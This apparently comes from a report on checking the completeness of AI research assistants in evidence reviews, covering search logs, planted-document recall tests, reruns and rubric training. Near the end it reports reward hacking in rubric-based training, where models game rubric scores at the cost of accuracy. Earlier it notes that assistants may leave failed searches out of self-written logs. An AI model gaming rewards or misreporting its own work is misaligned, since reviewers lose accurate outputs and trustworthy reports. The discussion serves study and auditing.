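Cochrane and three other organisations that set standards for evidence reviews support the aims of the RAISE guidance (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). In their joint statement, Flemyng and colleagues ask reviewers to tell readers the AI tool's name, version and date of use, what they used it for, and why they considered it sound. Where practical, reviewers should also publish the prompts and outputs and describe how they checked them. In slides on choosing a tool, Flemyng and Lenkewitz advise reviewers to consider not proceeding if they cannot monitor or audit the tool's outputs.

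Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, distinguish two kinds of check. If a model screens thousands of records, the team should test how well it performs that task within the review. If a model translates a search query, a person should verify the translation. They acknowledge that the field has not agreed on how well a tool must perform. In *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, the software vendor Nested Knowledge interprets the April 2026 guidance to mean that AI search is suitable only for scoping or as a supplement to a conventional search.

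Each record helps with a different one of the five points at which an item can drop out.

| Record to ask for | Loss it makes checkable | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Registers searched and people contacted | Nobody published or disclosed the item | Look for a register that the assistant did not search |
| Exact queries, databases, limits and dates | The search did not return it | Try other words or another index |
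| Everything retrieved, and how much of each item the assistant read | The assistant did not read it | Open the failed and partly read files |
| The scope and a reason for each exclusion | The assistant judged it unimportant | Sample the exclusions and test the reasons |
| Notes on each source | It dropped out during drafting | Compare the notes with the report |

### Logs can have gaps too

The software that runs the searches should write the search log, because an assistant writing it from memory can omit a failed search as easily as it can omit a trial from the report.

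The reader can then check that the numbers add up. In the school meals review, the 40 trials kept and 2,400 records discarded account for all 2,440 records retrieved. If the log gave reasons for only 2,300 exclusions, the reader would know that 100 were unexplained. But this check would not reveal an unlogged search, because its results would be missing from both the count of records retrieved and the counts of those kept and discarded. The reader might detect one by comparing the log with the search provider's bill, if the bill counts queries.

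A complete list of queries may not be enough to reproduce the results. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes an AI research assistant, reports that repeating the same query within a short interval returned, on average, only about 7.7 of the same top ten snippets. The log therefore needs to include the results as well as the queries. Searches by people can also be hard to reproduce. Rethlefsen and colleagues cite a study in which only 64% of reviews co-authored by a librarian had reproducible searches.

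### Planting documents that should be found

A reader can also test the assistant directly by planting documents it should report. The buyer could add 20 contracts with change-of-control clauses to a private copy of the data room and count how many appear in the report. If the assistant reports 16, its recall on the planted contracts is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 94%. A ministry can't plant trials in a public database, so it would have to use a known-item test instead, checking whether the assistant finds trials that the ministry already knows about but hasn't mentioned to it.

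Planted items mislead if they are easier to find than real ones. Suppose the 20 contracts the buyer planted are clean files that all use the phrase "change of control", and the assistant reports 19 of them. The buyer would estimate the assistant's recall at 95% and infer that it found 24 of about 25 real contracts. In fact there are 30, and the assistant missed six, some because they say "transfer of shares" and one because it is a bad scan. A planted contract might also be easier to find because it names a company with no other connection to the business.

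The program tests that Chen and colleagues filtered with one known-correct program show how large this effect can be. The remaining tests wrongly rejected 1.0% of correct programs written by the Qwen model family, which had also written the tests, but 6.4% of correct programs written by other model families.

The best items to plant are ones that earlier searches missed and a person later found. The buyer can imitate these by rewording clauses and scanning some pages badly, and can then calculate recall separately for easy and hard items. A high score on the hard items is more reassuring, but it covers only the difficulties the buyer thought of.

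### Why not just run the search again?

Machine search is now cheap enough that the official could run several models several times and combine the results, instead of sampling one report for gaps. Claude Opus 5 averaged $3.32 a question in OpenRouter's best run, and at that price ten complete reruns would cost about $33.

Repeated runs do turn up new material. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. They compared each pair of reports using Jaccard similarity, the number of items in both reports divided by the number in either:

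J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The median overlap between two reports was 0.12 for the things they named, such as companies, products and hacking groups, and just over 0.01 for the web addresses they cited. A typical report cited 79 pages, so two reports would share only about two. New names were still appearing at a fairly steady rate after ten runs.

Some of this variation may be harmless, because two pages can support the same fact. Agreement was also much higher for hacking groups and countries, which are relatively few, than for security products and techniques. Pykälä and Kaski tested one system with one prompt and did not assess which differences mattered.

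Other tests support this. In *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), research agents from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran the same prompt three times, and each agent's references overlapped little between runs. Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, compared four AI tools with a librarian's search over sixteen runs. Requests in ordinary language often returned too few papers, and few of those were on the librarian's list. Having the tools write formal database queries produced more papers that a reader could trace, but the results still changed from run to run.

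A second run will therefore probably find something that the first one missed. But if some items are hard for every model to find, further runs won't reach them. Let h be the share of relevant items that no run can find, and p the chance that a run finds any one of the others. If the runs are otherwise independent, then

recall after r runs = (1 − h) × (1 − (1 − p)^r).

With h = 15% and p = 60%, one run finds 51% of the relevant items, two find 71%, five find 84% and ten find 85%. By then new runs add almost nothing, so the list looks complete even though 15% of the items are still missing. If every item had the same 51% chance of turning up in each run, five runs would find 97%.

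Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. The rate was higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of the models' correlation may come from events that surprised everyone.

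Neither study tested searching, so they do not show how often two research assistants miss the same document, but they do give a reason not to treat agreement between models as proof that nothing is missing. Like a critic, a second model is more likely to help if it searches differently, for example by using another database, another language or the citations of known trials.

Reruns also leave a person with more to judge. Ten reports like those in Pykälä and Kaski's test would cite roughly 700 different pages. Glancing at each for 30 seconds would take about six hours, and opening them all at nine minutes each would take over 100 hours. A model could sort the pages first, but someone would have to tell it what matters, and models given no written rubric disagree about that. Checking an AI's search can also be slow. Wills, who designs searches for a living, expects that checking an AI's translation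 of a query for another database would take about as long as translating it by hand (*Comprehensive Systematic and Scoping Review Searches and AI Tools*, 2026).

The objection is still a good reason to change the 20-hour plan. A second model could run the two fresh searches for a few dollars, and the official could spend most of the five hours saved checking the results. Five hours is enough to screen 600 abstracts or read 33 full texts.

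### Training assistants to cover more

Developers can also train assistants to leave less out by rewarding reports that meet a rubric, or list of criteria. But a model writing the rubric for a question may overlook the same things as the assistant.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, write the research request last instead of first, as is usual. Their software picks a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers, and a model splits it into narrower questions. It keeps a question only if it can find documents that help answer it, and repeats the process to build a tree up to three levels deep. The model then turns the most specific questions into criteria and writes a research request that covers them. A second model checks that the request and the criteria match. Each task has seven criteria on average.

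During training, a judge model scores each report from 0 to 4 on every criterion, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. The coverage reward is the weighted average

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where sᵢ is the rescaled score on criterion i and wᵢ is the criterion's importance. This makes up half of the total reward, and the rest depends on format, citations and use of the search tools.

On a benchmark of scientific questions, the original model met 42.8% of the rubric when it could search, and the trained model met 86.4%. Most of the gain came from learning to imitate 200 example reports, which raised the score to 78.4% before the rubric reward was used. The order of construction also mattered. After 75 training steps, criteria from the tree gave an average score of 67.1 across three benchmarks, compared with 64.8 for criteria that a model wrote from the request alone.

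Zhu and colleagues also tested the rubrics on 750 reports in which they had changed several facts, such as names and dates. With the tree-based rubrics, the original report scored higher than the altered one 93.9% of the time. The researchers did not delete facts, so this test doesn't show whether the rubrics would detect omissions. The criteria also come from the documents the software retrieved, so training does not reward an assistant for covering anything this retrieval missed.

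An incomplete rubric can make reports worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions. Graders using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, but graders without it preferred the original's, even when training used a strong judge. The trained model's answers were more complete by the rubric's standard but less accurate, concise and relevant.

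The judge can miss omissions as well. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit that three stronger models all rejected. In about 70% of them, the judge had accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion or had credited content the answer didn't state. The weaker of their two judges made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the proportions of each type were almost the same.

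*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes another problem with adding up the criteria. An answer can make up for missing a critical item by covering easier ones. Suppose a rubric for the data room gives five points for a deal-breaking clause and one point for each of ten routine clauses. A report that includes all the routine clauses but misses the deal-breaking one scores 10 out of 15, while a report that includes the deal-breaking clause and four routine ones scores 9. A developer could prevent this by giving no credit to any report that misses a critical item.

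That works only if the rubric includes the critical item. Developers can make a rubric harder to exploit by hiding a random selection of its criteria at each training step, but *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that such methods don't fix the rubric's own defects. It proposes repairing the rubric before training starts, which still requires a person or model to notice what is missing.
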